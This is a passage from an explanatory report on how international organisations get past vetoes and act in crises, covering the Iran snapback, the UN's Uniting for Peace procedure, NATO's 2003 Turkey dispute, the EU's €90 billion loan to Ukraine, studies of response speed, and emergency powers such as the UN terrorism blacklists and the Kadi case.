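France, Germany and the United Kingdom were still in the agreement. By 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, far above the agreed limit of 3.67% and close to the level used in weapons. It restricted international inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June. The three European governments offered to postpone the deadline for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and they notified the Council on 28 August.

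On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so the western vetoes were not needed to block it. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

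The thirty-day snapback process was slower than most of the EU's packages against Russia, but its result was more certain. Once the three governments had sent their letter, their opponents needed nine votes and the agreement of all five permanent members to stop the sanctions from returning.

Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are back. They argue that the Europeans failed to meet their own commitments and skipped the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, so the European notification had no legal effect. The Europeans reply that they opened that procedure in January 2020, after Iran began to exceed the limits. Iran answers that it exceeded them only because the United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions.

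The wording of the resolution favours the Europeans, because a participant's belief that Iran is at fault is enough to start the countdown, without a finding by the Council. But the complaint about fairness has some merit. The state that first abandoned the agreement was an ally of the three that enforced it, and Iran could not use the snapback against the United States.

### Who applies the restored sanctions

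The old resolutions ban arms sales to Iran, forbid it to enrich uranium, restrict its missile programme and freeze the assets of listed people and companies. They bind every UN member, but how governments have applied them has depended largely on their view of the dispute. The EU restored its own related sanctions on 29 September 2025, including a ban on buying Iranian crude oil, and the United Kingdom acted within days. Turkey, which has close trade ties with Iran, froze the assets of dozens of Iranian companies and individuals on 1 October.

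On 18 October, the original expiry date, China, Iran and Russia wrote to the UN that resolution 2231 had ended and its provisions no longer applied. Russia and China also objected to reviving the committee and the panel of experts that had once supervised the sanctions. The committee decides by consensus, so the two governments could obstruct enforcement of the sanctions, whose return they had been unable to stop in the Council.

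China has remained the main buyer of Iranian oil, which limits the economic pressure on Iran but does not in itself breach the UN sanctions, because they never banned ordinary oil purchases. The sanctions have not restored inspections either. In November 2025 Iran cancelled an inspection arrangement it had made with the International Atomic Energy Agency two months earlier. American and Israeli attacks on Iran in 2026 have made it nearly impossible to isolate the effect of the sanctions.

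The snapback could also be used only once. The restored resolutions contain no such mechanism, so lifting the sanctions again would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

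## Moving a blocked decision to another body

The snapback on Iran worked because governments had agreed to it ten years before they needed it. Without such a rule, governments facing a holdout can sometimes take the decision to a forum where the holdout has no seat or no veto. The euro countries did this in 2010 when they set up a rescue company in Luxembourg. But the second forum often has less power than the first. It may only be able to make recommendations, or to bind the countries that join.

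### NATO's committee without France

According to the German broadcaster DW, the United States asked its NATO allies in mid-January 2003 to help protect Turkey, which borders Iraq, as it prepared for war with Iraq. It asked for radar aircraft, anti-missile batteries and teams trained to deal with chemical and biological weapons. France, Germany and Belgium accepted that they had to defend Turkey but objected to the timing, because UN inspectors were still looking for weapons in Iraq and military preparations might suggest that the allies had already accepted a war.

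On 6 February Lord Robertson, the Secretary General, put the planning request under a silence procedure. RFE/RL (2003), a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that all three governments objected before the procedure expired on the morning of 10 February. Turkey then invoked Article 4, the first time any ally had done so. American officials gave the three governments a day to change their minds, but none did.

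On 16 February Robertson concluded that the Council could get no further and took the matter to the Defence Planning Committee. France was the only ally not on the committee, because it had left NATO's integrated military structure in 1966. The French government agreed to the transfer.

That left two of the three holdouts, Germany and Belgium. The committee also worked by consensus, so either could still have blocked the decision, and the talks lasted 13 hours. Belgium wanted an assurance that NATO would not be helping to plan an invasion, according to DW's *Belgium Proposes Compromise in NATO Dispute* (2003). NATO said in its published text that the decision "relates only to the defence of Turkey" and does not prejudge later decisions by NATO or the Security Council. The committee asked military planners only for advice on the three kinds of help. It authorised the measures three days later,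 according to the chronology in NATO's *Consultations on measures to protect Turkey* (2003).

Moving the decision to another body produced an agreement within a week of the broken silence, though about a month after the American request. The timing may also have helped, because France and Belgium had said they would hold out until the chief inspectors reported to the Security Council on 14 February, and the agreement came on the 16th.

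The decision had full legal force, since NATO's commanders could act on it as they would on a Council decision. Robertson told reporters that he would still have preferred a decision by all nineteen allies. He also insisted that France remained committed to Turkey's defence and had only thought the measures premature.

The dispute damaged trust more than the short delay harmed Turkey, which Iraq never attacked. RFE/RL reported that American officials accused the three governments of "gambling with the alliance's future". In the Financial Times, Dempsey (2003) called the episode one of the most serious crises in NATO's history. The dispute also prompted the calls in Washington for weighted voting. But the anger was partly about the war itself, and a faster procedure would not have settled whether to invade Iraq. Germany opposed NATO's planning for the Dutch batteries that went to Turkey even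 as it supplied missiles for them.

NATO can no longer use this route. France rejoined the military structure in 2009, and in 2010 the allies abolished the Defence Planning Committee and gave its work to the Council. Even before then, the route could bypass only France. If Germany or Belgium had refused to give way, the allies would have had no other committee to turn to.

### From the Security Council to the General Assembly

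The UN has a standing procedure for moving a blocked decision from the Security Council to the General Assembly, which the Assembly created during the Korean War. The Council could authorise the defence of South Korea in June 1950 only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. When the Soviet delegate returned in August and began using the veto, the United States and its allies turned to the Assembly, where no country has a veto. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly adopted the procedure in a resolution known as "Uniting for Peace", by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions.

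1. The procedure applies when the permanent members disagree and the Security Council therefore fails to act on a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. Nine members of the Council, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency special session of the Assembly. The Council's vote on this is procedural, so the veto does not apply.
3. The Assembly can meet within 24 hours of the request.
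4. It may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Important resolutions need two thirds of the members present and voting.

The main limit is that the Assembly can only recommend action, which governments may lawfully ignore, whereas the Security Council can order every UN member to apply sanctions. The Soviet Union argued in 1950 that even the power to recommend went too far, because the UN Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace.

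The Assembly got its best result from the procedure in 1956, after Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Britain and France vetoed a Council resolution on 30 October, and the Council referred the crisis to the Assembly the next day. On 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire, and within days it set up the UN's first armed peacekeeping force. Egypt agreed to let the troops in, and the United States persuaded Britain to stop by applying heavy financial pressure. After the Soviet Union refused to pay for the force, the International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the Assembly had been entitled to create it, but that only the Security Council could order enforcement against a state.

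The Council used the procedure in 2022 for the first time since 1982, after Russia invaded Ukraine. On 25 February, a day after the invasion began, Russia vetoed a resolution that had 11 votes in favour, with China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstaining. Two days later the same 11 members voted to call an emergency session of the Assembly, a decision Russia could not veto. The session opened on 28 February, and on 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw.

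The process took five days from the veto, about as long as one of the EU's early sanctions packages, and Russia ignored the result. The Assembly had more effect on matters it controls. On 7 April it voted 93 to 24, with 58 abstentions, to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council, whose members it elects. In November it recommended creating a register of the damage Russia had caused. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation that had expelled Russia, set up the register the following May.

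Support in the Assembly can also fade. In February 2025 a resolution on the war in Ukraine passed with only 93 votes in favour, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. A substitute forum whose decisions carry only political weight loses much of its value when its majority shrinks. A large majority makes it harder for a permanent member to claim that only a small group of rivals opposes it.

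### A debate after every veto

On 26 April 2022 the Assembly adopted, by consensus, a proposal from Liechtenstein that requires its president to call a debate within ten working days of every veto. The debate covers the blocked matter, and the requirement is waived if an emergency session is already dealing with it. The Assembly invites the Security Council to send a report beforehand. The country that cast the veto may speak first but does not have to attend. The Assembly can end the debate without adopting anything.

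China and Russia were the first to face such a debate, in June 2022, after they vetoed new sanctions on North Korea. Both defended their votes. Permanent members now routinely explain their vetoes to the full membership, which improves the process because other governments can respond on the record.

The rule has not made vetoes rarer. Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, compared with one in 2021. Russia, China and the United States seem willing to accept the embarrassment when an important interest is at stake. The rule may have discouraged a few vetoes, but nobody can count them because there is no record of a government deciding not to block a draft.

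The Assembly can also follow a veto with a decision of its own. In April 2024 the United States vetoed full UN membership for Palestine. On 10 May the Assembly voted 143 to 9, with 25 abstentions, to give the Palestinian delegation the right to sit among the member states and propose texts. It could not grant membership or voting rights, because the Charter requires the Security Council to recommend new members first.

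### The €90 billion loan to Ukraine

Enhanced cooperation lets a smaller group of EU member states, at least nine, use the EU's usual institutions to pass a law that binds only those taking part. Member states had used it successfully only four times since it took effect in 1999, on subjects such as divorce and patents. The fifth use was the loan to Ukraine, according to Peters, Przetacznik and Maes (2026), in *EU support for Ukraine for 2026–2027*, a briefing for the European Parliament.

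EU leaders agreed to the loan on 18 December 2025, after Belgium's objections ended the plan to use Russia's frozen assets. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia let the others go ahead on condition that they themselves would pay nothing. The other 24 countries would cover the interest, which the Commission put at about €3 billion a year from 2028. Ukraine has to repay the loan only if Russia pays it reparations.

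The Commission proposed three laws on 14 January 2026, and the European Parliament passed or consented to all of them within a month under its urgent procedure. The Council's voting rules differed among the three laws.

| Law | Vote needed in the Council | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Creates the loan | Qualified majority | Adopted in February 2026 |
| Lets money flow through the Ukraine Facility, an existing aid fund | Qualified majority | Adopted in February 2026 |
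| Changes the EU's long-term budget to guarantee the loan | Unanimity of all 27 | Blocked on 20 February, adopted on 23 April |

The third law needed unanimity because the 24 wanted to back their borrowing with a guarantee that belongs to all 27 countries. The Irish Times' *Hungary blocks €90bn EU loan to Ukraine days before war anniversary* (2026) explained that they planned to use the budget's "headroom", the gap between what the EU may collect from its members and what it plans to spend. The 24 could in principle have given national guarantees instead, as the euro countries did for their rescue company, but they would probably have had to wait for several parliaments to approve them.

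Orbán had accepted the arrangement in December, and it cost Hungary nothing, but he blocked the budget change because of the pipeline dispute. Ukraine expected a budget gap in April, and a planned IMF programme worth about €8 billion depended on the EU loan.

The release followed Orbán's election defeat, but oil also reached Hungary and Slovakia again on 23 April, the day the Council adopted the last law, according to Michigan Public's *EU approves a $106 billion loan package to help Ukraine* (2026). Orbán's outgoing government was still in office, which suggests that the oil mattered as well as the election. UNITED24 Media reported that Magyar, his successor, had also said he would not block the loan but would keep Hungary out of it.

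Ukraine received the first €3.2 billion on 25 June (Liboreiro, 2026, *Ukraine gets €3.2 billion from EU support loan, von der Leyen says*), 189 days after the leaders' agreement. The Hungarian block lasted 62 of those days, and the EU took another 63 to make the payment after the block ended, so the veto was an important cause of delay but not the only one. By 20 November the Commission had paid out about €31 billion of the €45 billion planned for 2026, based on figures from the European Commission (2026, *Commission disburses another €1.71 billion to Ukraine*) and The Brussels Times (2026, *EU delivers largest-ever €7.9 billion aid package to bolster Ukraine reforms*).

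Of the substitute decisions described so far, this one has the firmest legal basis outside NATO. It is binding EU law, Parliament voted on it, and the three countries that stayed out had agreed to let it happen. In December, Just Security had judged the plan by a test for emergency measures that requires a real emergency, broad consensus, time limits and protection for vulnerable groups. It found that the loan would easily pass, but that borrowing against Russian assets would have been hard to justify over the opposition of a sizeable minority.

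The opt-outs led to a dispute when Ukraine needed more money. In November 2026 the Commission proposed another €45 billion for 2027, and Bulgaria joined the three countries that did not want to take part. Merz responded that Germany would not approve the EU's 2028–2034 budget unless all 27 members helped to finance Ukraine, according to EUalive's *EU tables €45bn Ukraine loan* (2026). Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, called this blackmail.

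Merz's complaint is reasonable, because an exemption that three countries received as a one-off is becoming a standing discount for any country that asks. But he was using a veto over one decision to win another, two months after Germany had signed the letter asking governments not to link foreign policy to unrelated disputes. Germany would reply that both disputes are about who pays. B.T.'s *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026) reported that 24 countries supported the new loan at a summit on 26 November, although Bulgaria supported only the non-military part. The budget talks failed early the next morning and left the loan unsettled. Leaders planned to try again on 17 and 18 December, according to ABC News' *A Ukraine loan is in limbo after EU budget talks stall* (2026).

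### Coalitions formed for one task

Willing governments can also act outside the institution. In a 2023 International Affairs article, Yf Reykers, John Karlsrud and colleagues describe ad hoc coalitions as groups that states form at short notice for a specific task and a limited time. Such a coalition avoids the veto problem because governments that disagree do not join. However, it can use only the powers its members already have, such as sending their own troops or money.

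The Ukraine Defense Contact Group shows how quickly states can act this way. The United States convened more than 40 countries at its Ramstein air base in Germany on 26 April 2022, two months after the invasion, to coordinate arms for Ukraine. NATO as an organisation was not sending weapons and would have needed every ally's consent to start.

Coalitions can be slow. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, announced their own monitoring team that October, and it published its first report in May 2025. The team can publish evidence, but unlike the UN experts it does not report to the Security Council or speak for it. The sanctions are still binding because the veto ended only the UN monitoring.

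Accountability is usually weaker in a coalition, which may have no common budget and no parliament or court to answer to. The coalition against the Islamic State, which the United States assembled in 2014, left each member to decide whether to admit its own air strikes. In June 2015 a Dutch strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, killed about 70 civilians. The Dutch government acknowledged its role only in November 2019, after journalists revealed it. Survivors of a coalition strike may not know which government to ask about it. NATO operations have had secrecy problems too, so the difference is one of degree.

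Malte Brosig and Karlsrud argued in International Affairs in 2024 that coalitions can also "deinstitutionalise" international organisations, by getting governments used to bypassing the organisations' procedures and by drawing away money and tasks. They studied the force that Nigeria and its neighbours used against the jihadist group Boko Haram around Lake Chad. The African Union authorised the force in 2015, but those countries ran it. The EU first sent its support through the African Union, but this was slow, and in 2021 the EU created a fund that could pay such coalitions directly. Each direct payment made sense on its own, but the change left the African Union with less influence over a force acting in its name. Members could also leave the coalition easily, as Niger did in March 2025.

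The parent body sometimes takes over the work later. In July 2024 NATO's leaders agreed to take over much of the coordination of arms and training for Ukraine from the American-led coalition, partly to protect that work from a change of policy in Washington. Hungary had promised a month earlier not to block this, in return for a guarantee that it would not have to take part or pay. The coalition had given NATO two years to reach an agreement that it could not have reached at the start of the war.

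## How fast these bodies have acted

Researchers have seldom timed emergency procedures themselves. They have mostly timed peace operations, which governments launch once a conflict has become a crisis, and EU laws, most of which are routine. Their results help separate the effect of voting rules on speed from the effects of money, personal ties and national parliaments.

### Why the African Union was faster than the EU

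For her book *Time to React*, the political scientist Heidi Hardt assembled the first dataset on how quickly regional organisations respond to conflicts. It covers 61 peace operations between 1991 and 2009 by the African Union (AU), the EU, the Organization of American States and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Hardt measured the time from a request by the host government or the UN to the start of the operation on the ground. The AU took 3.8 months on average and the EU took 6, with the other two in between, according to Michael Snyder's review in The Global Observatory, *New Book Suggests Rigid Norms Delay Crisis Response Times*.

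The EU had far more money and military equipment, so Hardt interviewed 50 ambassadors and looked for the explanation in how they dealt with one another. AU ambassadors did much of their bargaining off the record, in hallways and over dinner, and many regarded their colleagues as friends. EU ambassadors described endless meetings in a "businesslike atmosphere". One ambassador told Hardt that it was much easier to do business with people after talking to them about Formula 1 and football.

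Her most striking example comes from the OSCE, where every member has a veto. After Kosovo declared independence in 2008, Serbia threatened to end the organisation's mission there. The Serbian ambassador had made friends with other female ambassadors at a regular lunch, and she argued against her own government until it let the mission continue.

Formal rules may still explain part of the gap. The AU's Peace and Security Council has only 15 members and can decide by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus. An EU operation needed every member state to agree, and by 2007 there were 27.

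Snyder found Hardt's conclusions more persuasive than her methods. She did not control for the kind of operation, although governments probably hesitate longer over sending combat troops than a handful of civilian advisers. He also questioned whether faster is always better, since a battalion that arrives quickly without enough rifles may achieve less than one that arrives later. Informal bargaining also has the same weakness as silence procedures, in that outsiders cannot see who conceded what.

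### Waiting for troops

Troops may take a long time to arrive even after a quick decision. In *Only as fast as its troop contributors*, Lundgren, Oksamytna and Coleman (2021) measured how long troops took to reach 28 UN peacekeeping missions that the Security Council approved between 1991 and 2015. They counted troops in units of 100 and recorded the month each unit arrived. The median unit took one month to arrive in the fastest mission, in Somalia, and more than a year in the slowest, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These figures understate the delays because they exclude troops that governments promised but never sent.

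Other things being equal, requiring parliament to approve foreign deployments lengthened the median wait before deployment from four months to six, although the estimate was less certain in some versions of the analysis. Countries that had taken in refugees from the conflict were about 65% more likely to deploy in any given month.

Larger defence budgets helped countries deploy faster only in a mission's first months. Countries that spent little per soldier deployed faster, probably because the UN paid every government the same $1,428 per soldier per month. Pakistan, which spent about a tenth as much per soldier as South Africa, sent its peacekeepers about twice as fast. Lundgren and colleagues interpret this finding cautiously because spending per soldier also reflects training and readiness.

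### Timing each stage separately

A single figure for elapsed time may not show where the delay occurred. Reykers (2024), in *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations*, proposed measuring separately how long a body takes to recognise a crisis, decide on measures and carry them out. His model also accounts for how precise and binding the measures are, so that a vague appeal issued in a day does not count as equal to a detailed, binding order issued in a week. He tested it on the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa.

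The dates of that epidemic illustrate the method.

- Recognition: The virus began spreading among people in Guinea in December 2013, but nobody identified it until March 2014. The WHO declared an outbreak on 23 March, according to *Commemorating a decade of service*, an account of Nigeria's medical deployment.
- Decision: The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after declaring the outbreak. The AU authorised the immediate deployment of civilian and military health workers the same month. The UN set up its Ebola mission, UNMEER, on 19 September, as *Between Securitisation and Neglect* recounts, 42 days after the WHO's declaration.
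- Implementation: UNMEER operated until July 2015. The International Peace Institute's *Mission to Stop Ebola* (2017) reports that critics found it too top-down at first and that it failed early on to involve women's groups and affected communities. It later decentralised, and was better at giving operational direction than at coordinating its partners in the field.

How quickly these bodies acted depends on what counts as recognising the crisis. If the WHO recognised it in March, it took more than four months to decide. If it did so only in August, the UN decided fairly quickly, but the crisis had gone unrecognised for most of a year. WHO officials were already discussing an emergency declaration in early June, which supports the earlier date.

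Implementation can also come too late to have much effect. The United States pledged 3,000 troops in mid-September 2014 and built 11 treatment centres in Liberia, but the Ebola epidemic there was already receding when the centres opened. By April 2015 the centres had treated 28 Ebola patients.

Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) compared the first weeks of the 2026 Ebola epidemic with five earlier outbreaks. It found that the epidemic was detected late, but that the early response was then prompt.

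### Does majority voting save time?

Governments that want fewer vetoes in the EU assume that majority voting is faster, and most studies of EU legislation have found that it is. Schulz and König (2000) found that majority voting shortened the time between a Commission proposal and a decision, while the European Parliament's participation lengthened it. These two factors had far larger effects than any others they measured. König (2007) examined all Commission proposals from 1984 to 1999 and found that majority voting sped up decisions even though lawmaking as a whole was slowing down. Golub (2007) considered the statistics in four earlier studies unreliable, but he also found, using his own model, that majority voting had sped up the most important types of legislation.

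In *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, Häge (2012) accepted that earlier studies had similar findings but doubted that they had isolated the cause. Häge compared legislation before and after the Lisbon Treaty, which changed the rules in many fields in December 2009. Where the treaty gave Parliament an equal say, the Council took more than twice as long. Häge found the effect of the voting rule practically impossible to identify because real cases include too few combinations of rules to compare.

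Other evidence also weakens the case that majority voting saves much time. Among directives adopted between 1990 and 2019, the voting rule made no measurable difference to the length of negotiations after 2004. The formal rule does not always reflect how ministers decided, as in the years after the Luxembourg Compromise. There is therefore no reliable figure for how many days a majority vote saves.

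Article 122 removes both the single-government veto and Parliament's vote. Ordinary EU legislation takes 586 days on average from proposal to signature, and Parliament's absence may save as much time as the voting rule does. But Parliament can act quickly, as it did with the 2023 ammunition law.

### What faster advice leaves out

Speed can also change whose advice a body hears. In *Time frames*, Eijking (2026) studied rapid-response mechanisms at the WHO and the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. He argues that these mechanisms shift authority from individual scientists to the staff who run data systems, favour large, uniform datasets over debate between experts, and draw advisers from an organisation's existing pool.

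WHO staff use software to search news reports and other sources for signs of an outbreak, and combine the results with surveillance data and reports from country offices. They then rate the risk as low, moderate, high or very high. The WHO can release up to $500,000 within 24 hours of approving a request for an event it has graded as an emergency. A single risk rating is easy to act on, but it leaves out disagreement among the people who contributed to it. Eijking fears that this removes checks on overconfidence, and cites psychological research suggesting that people under time pressure tend to stick to their first judgement.

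He calls his argument a "speculative exercise" and bases it mainly on the organisations' own documents, which cannot show whether faster assessments have led to worse decisions. The WHO still convenes its Emergency Committee for the most serious cases, although the members usually come from closely related fields. Officials can also be overconfident when they assess a threat slowly. In 2014 WHO officials first judged that Ebola would have only moderate consequences for public health, and they still thought so three months later.

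### A hundred days for a ceasefire

The UN Security Council took months to adopt its first resolution on COVID-19, even though it had a fast way to vote. On 23 March 2020, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global ceasefire so that countries at war could fight the virus. The Council could not meet in its chamber, but within days it set up a procedure that gave members 24 hours to vote in writing, and on 30 March it used this procedure to adopt four resolutions on other subjects. It did not adopt a resolution endorsing the ceasefire until 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal and 153 days after the WHO declared an emergency.

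The main obstacle was whether to mention the WHO. China wanted the resolution to support the organisation, while the United States, which accused the WHO of favouring China, did not want it mentioned. France and Tunisia, which led the drafting, tried a compromise that referred only to "specialized health agencies". The United States objected on 8 May, during a silence procedure. All fifteen members eventually supported a version that cited an April General Assembly resolution on the pandemic instead of mentioning the WHO.

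Nobody on the Council openly opposed a ceasefire. Resolution 2532 demanded an end to fighting in all the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days. It exempted operations against the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and other groups the Council had designated as terrorist.

The delay mattered because several armed groups had declared ceasefires in the spring in response to Guterres. Colombia's ELN guerrillas observed one in April and then let it lapse. In July they cited the resolution and offered a new 90-day ceasefire, but the Colombian government refused. An earlier resolution would have come while some of the spring ceasefires were still in force, though it might not have persuaded either side.

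### The cases compared

The times in the table below run from an event, a request or a formal proposal, depending on the procedure. Times that run from a proposal, including most of the EU ones, exclude the preparation before it.

| Mechanism and case | Trigger | Decision | Elapsed time | What was authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared text, no objection: NATO's Article 5 | 11 Sept 2001 | 12 Sept 2001 | 1 day | Conditional pledge of collective defence |
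| Advance delegation: Eastern Sentry | 9–10 Sept 2025 | 12 Sept 2025 | Under 3 days | Stronger air defences in the east |
| Dual key: Srebrenica | 6 July 1995 | 11 July 1995 | 5 days | A limited air attack |
| Dual key, after reform: Sarajevo | 28 Aug 1995 | 28 Aug 1995 | Same day | UN consent to air strikes |
| WHO alarm: Ebola in West Africa | 23 Mar 2014 | 8 Aug 2014 | 138 days | Warning and non-binding advice |
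| WHO alarm: COVID-19 | 31 Dec 2019 | 30 Jan 2020 | 30 days | Warning and non-binding advice |
| WHO alarm: Ebola in central Africa | 15 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 2 days | Warning and non-binding advice |
| EU majority vote: gas savings | 20 July 2022 | 26 July 2022 | 6 days | 15% cut in gas use, with exemptions |
| EU majority vote: SAFE | 19 Mar 2025 | 27 May 2025 | 69 days | Up to €150 billion in defence loans |
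| EU majority vote: Russian assets | 3 Dec 2025 | 12 Dec 2025 | 9 days | Open-ended freeze |
| Law agreed in advance: refugees from Ukraine | 24 Feb 2022 | 4 Mar 2022 | 8 days | Residence, work and schooling |
| New body: euro rescue company | 7 May 2010 | 10 May 2010 | Just over 2 days | €440 billion fund, unable to lend until August |
| Different committee: defence of Turkey | Mid-Jan 2003 | 16 Feb 2003 | About a month | Military planning |
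| Different forum: General Assembly on Ukraine | 25 Feb 2022 | 2 Mar 2022 | 5 days | Non-binding demand that Russia withdraw |
| Smaller group: €90 billion loan | 18 Dec 2025 | 23 Apr 2026 | 126 days | Loan to Ukraine |
| Unanimity: second sanctions package | 24 Feb 2022 | 25 Feb 2022 | 1 day | Measures on banks, aviation and Putin's assets |
| Unanimity: sixth sanctions package | 4 May 2022 | 3 June 2022 | 30 days | Oil embargo, except by pipeline |
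| Snapback: Iran | 28 Aug 2025 | 27 Sept 2025 | 30 days | Return of UN sanctions |
| Security Council vote: COVID-19 | 23 Mar 2020 | 1 July 2020 | 100 days | Demand for a ceasefire |

Eleven of the nineteen decisions took ten days or less, and the other eight took about a month or longer. Times varied as much within a procedure as between procedures. The WHO took between 2 and 138 days to declare an international health emergency under broadly the same rules, and of two sanctions packages that needed unanimity, one took 1 day and the other 30. Several of the fastest decisions authorised little immediate action.

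The table has a strong selection bias because it includes only cases that reached a decision. It omits the Russian drafts that failed in the General Assembly and the refugee crises of 2011 and 2015, when the EU did not use its temporary protection law. It also favours well-known cases, which are better documented. Governments often turn to a fast procedure when most of them already agree, so a short time does not prove that the procedure sped up the decision.

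## What happened to legitimacy afterwards

Governments may accept a decision during a crisis and turn against it later, and courts and voters often judge it only after the danger has passed. New powers can then become permanent (a ratchet), or members can limit or withdraw them (a rollback).

### Why emergency powers last

Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) argues in *International authority and the emergency problematique* that international organisations gain power in crises through sudden and very visible "authority leaps", usually with the support or at least the acquiescence of their most powerful members. In these leaps, the organisation's leaders escape the usual checks, curtail the rights of the states or people they govern, or do both, and justify this as necessary. Political scientists had mostly described a slow "mission creep", in which officials gradually stretch their mandates without governments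 noticing.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, leaders hardly had to argue that emergency measures were necessary. Less than three weeks later, the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1373 without a public debate. "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" said Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador to the UN. The resolution obliges every state to criminalise support for terrorism, freeze the assets of people involved in it and tighten border controls. The Council had mostly dealt with particular conflicts until then, but this was general legislation with no end date. Much of it came from a 1999 treaty that most states had not yet joined.

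In 2004 the Council proposed a second law of this kind, resolution 1540, to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Brazil, India, Pakistan and others objected that the UN Charter did not give the Council the power to legislate. The Council adopted the text with few changes. By 2014 hardly any government still objected to the Council legislating, and it passed further laws on foreign fighters that year and in 2017.

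Kreuder-Sonnen gives several reasons why emergency powers tend to last. The states that gain most from them can often block their repeal, which may require unanimity or a large majority. In international law, a practice that states tolerate can become a precedent. Judges also hesitate to strike down a measure while the crisis continues.

He may overstate how permanent some of these powers are. One of his examples is the "Troika's" power to review economic bills before the Greek parliament passed them. The Troika was the group of officials from the Commission, the ECB and the IMF who set and monitored the conditions of the euro rescue loans. Its power of review was a condition of a loan programme that ended in August 2018.

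In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi et al., 2021), a forum on books by Kreuder-Sonnen and the political theorist Jonathan White, Monika Heupel adds that the committee overseeing resolution 1540 made its new power look ordinary. It worked with established arms-control bodies, asked governments for the kind of reports they already wrote for other UN committees, and did not punish those that deliberately ignored the rules. She also cautions that governments that accepted particular laws on terrorism and weapons would not necessarily accept Council legislation on every subject.

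### Why some powers are rolled back

In an article for E-IR, Kreuder-Sonnen argues that rollback depends on which side can convince others that a measure is or is not proportionate.

- Necessity: defenders are more convincing while people still see the crisis as severe.
- Effectiveness: defenders benefit if they can point to clear signs that the measure works.
- Cost: opponents are more convincing when the measure intrudes on widely recognised rights, especially those of individuals.

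The WHO's experience fits this account, since member states wrote the powers it had used against SARS into law but restrained it after swine flu. The Security Council's counter-terrorism laws and its blacklists of terrorism suspects offer a closer comparison, because both had the same powerful supporters and grew out of the same threat. The laws mainly limited the freedom of governments and lasted, while the Council had to change the blacklists, which took away individuals' access to their money without a hearing.

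### The blacklists and the Kadi case

The Council began freezing the assets of people linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda before 2001 and added many more names after the September 11 attacks. A committee of its fifteen members decided on the names by consensus, using a silence procedure. One government proposed a name, and it was added unless another objected, typically within 48 hours. Removing a name also required consensus, so a single government could keep someone on the list indefinitely. Until 2006, a listed person could not request removal directly and had to persuade a government to do it.

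The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its sanctions list in October 2001 as an alleged associate of Osama bin Laden. The EU copied the list into its own law and froze his funds. He sued, and in 2005 a lower EU court ruled that it had almost no power to review the freeze, because UN obligations prevailed over EU law.

The EU's highest court overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. According to the European Court of Justice's *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat’s funds* (2008), judges could review the EU's own regulation without questioning the UN resolution behind it. The court accepted that the EU could not warn suspects beforehand, since a freeze only works as a surprise. But the EU should have given its reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and in almost seven years it had never told Kadi the evidence against him. This violated his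 rights to defend himself and to have a court review the case. The freeze also unjustifiably restricted his right to property, because the regulation gave him no way to put his case to the authorities.

The judges kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct these faults. They added that the sanctions might still prove justified.

The Commission then sent Kadi a short summary of reasons that it had obtained from the UN, considered his reply and renewed the freeze in November 2008. The EU's General Court annulled the renewal on 30 September 2010, again because it breached his rights of defence, as Agence Europe's *General Court annuls counter-terrorism regulation adopted in breach of rights of defence* (2010) reported. The Commission, the Council and the United Kingdom appealed. On 18 July 2013 the Court of Justice dismissed their appeals and held that the EU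 must be able to support at least one of its reasons with sufficient information or evidence. The EU had not done so for any of the allegations against Kadi. The UN had removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

The Council also faced pressure from other critics. In 2009 a Canadian federal judge compared a listed man's position to Kafka's *The Trial*, and the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe and a group of like-minded governments called for reform. Kreuder-Sonnen considers the critics' arguments decisive, because the sense of crisis had faded while the harm to individuals had become obvious. But the EU court also had legal power. If it kept annulling freezes, EU member states could not have carried out the Council's orders without breaking EU law. No court had comparable power over the Council's counter-terrorism laws, which may explain part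 of the difference.

### What the Ombudsperson can and cannot do

In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews removal requests from people on the al-Qaeda list. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee. Since June 2011 the Ombudsperson has also made recommendations, and a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep it. A member that disagrees can refer the case to the full Council, but needs a resolution to keep the name on the list. As with the snapback on Iran, the change reversed the effect of a veto, so a government that could once keep a person on the list by refusing consent now needs the support of others.

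The UN Security Council's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) states that, by September of that year, the committee had decided 102 requests after the full process, granting 71 and denying 31. The 70% success rate suggests that many people on the list no longer belonged there, although people with strong cases are probably more likely to apply.

The same report describes several limits.

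- The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough reason to keep a person on the list now, and does not review the original decision.
- The office depends on governments for evidence. In the two cases it completed during those six months, seven governments did not reply at all.
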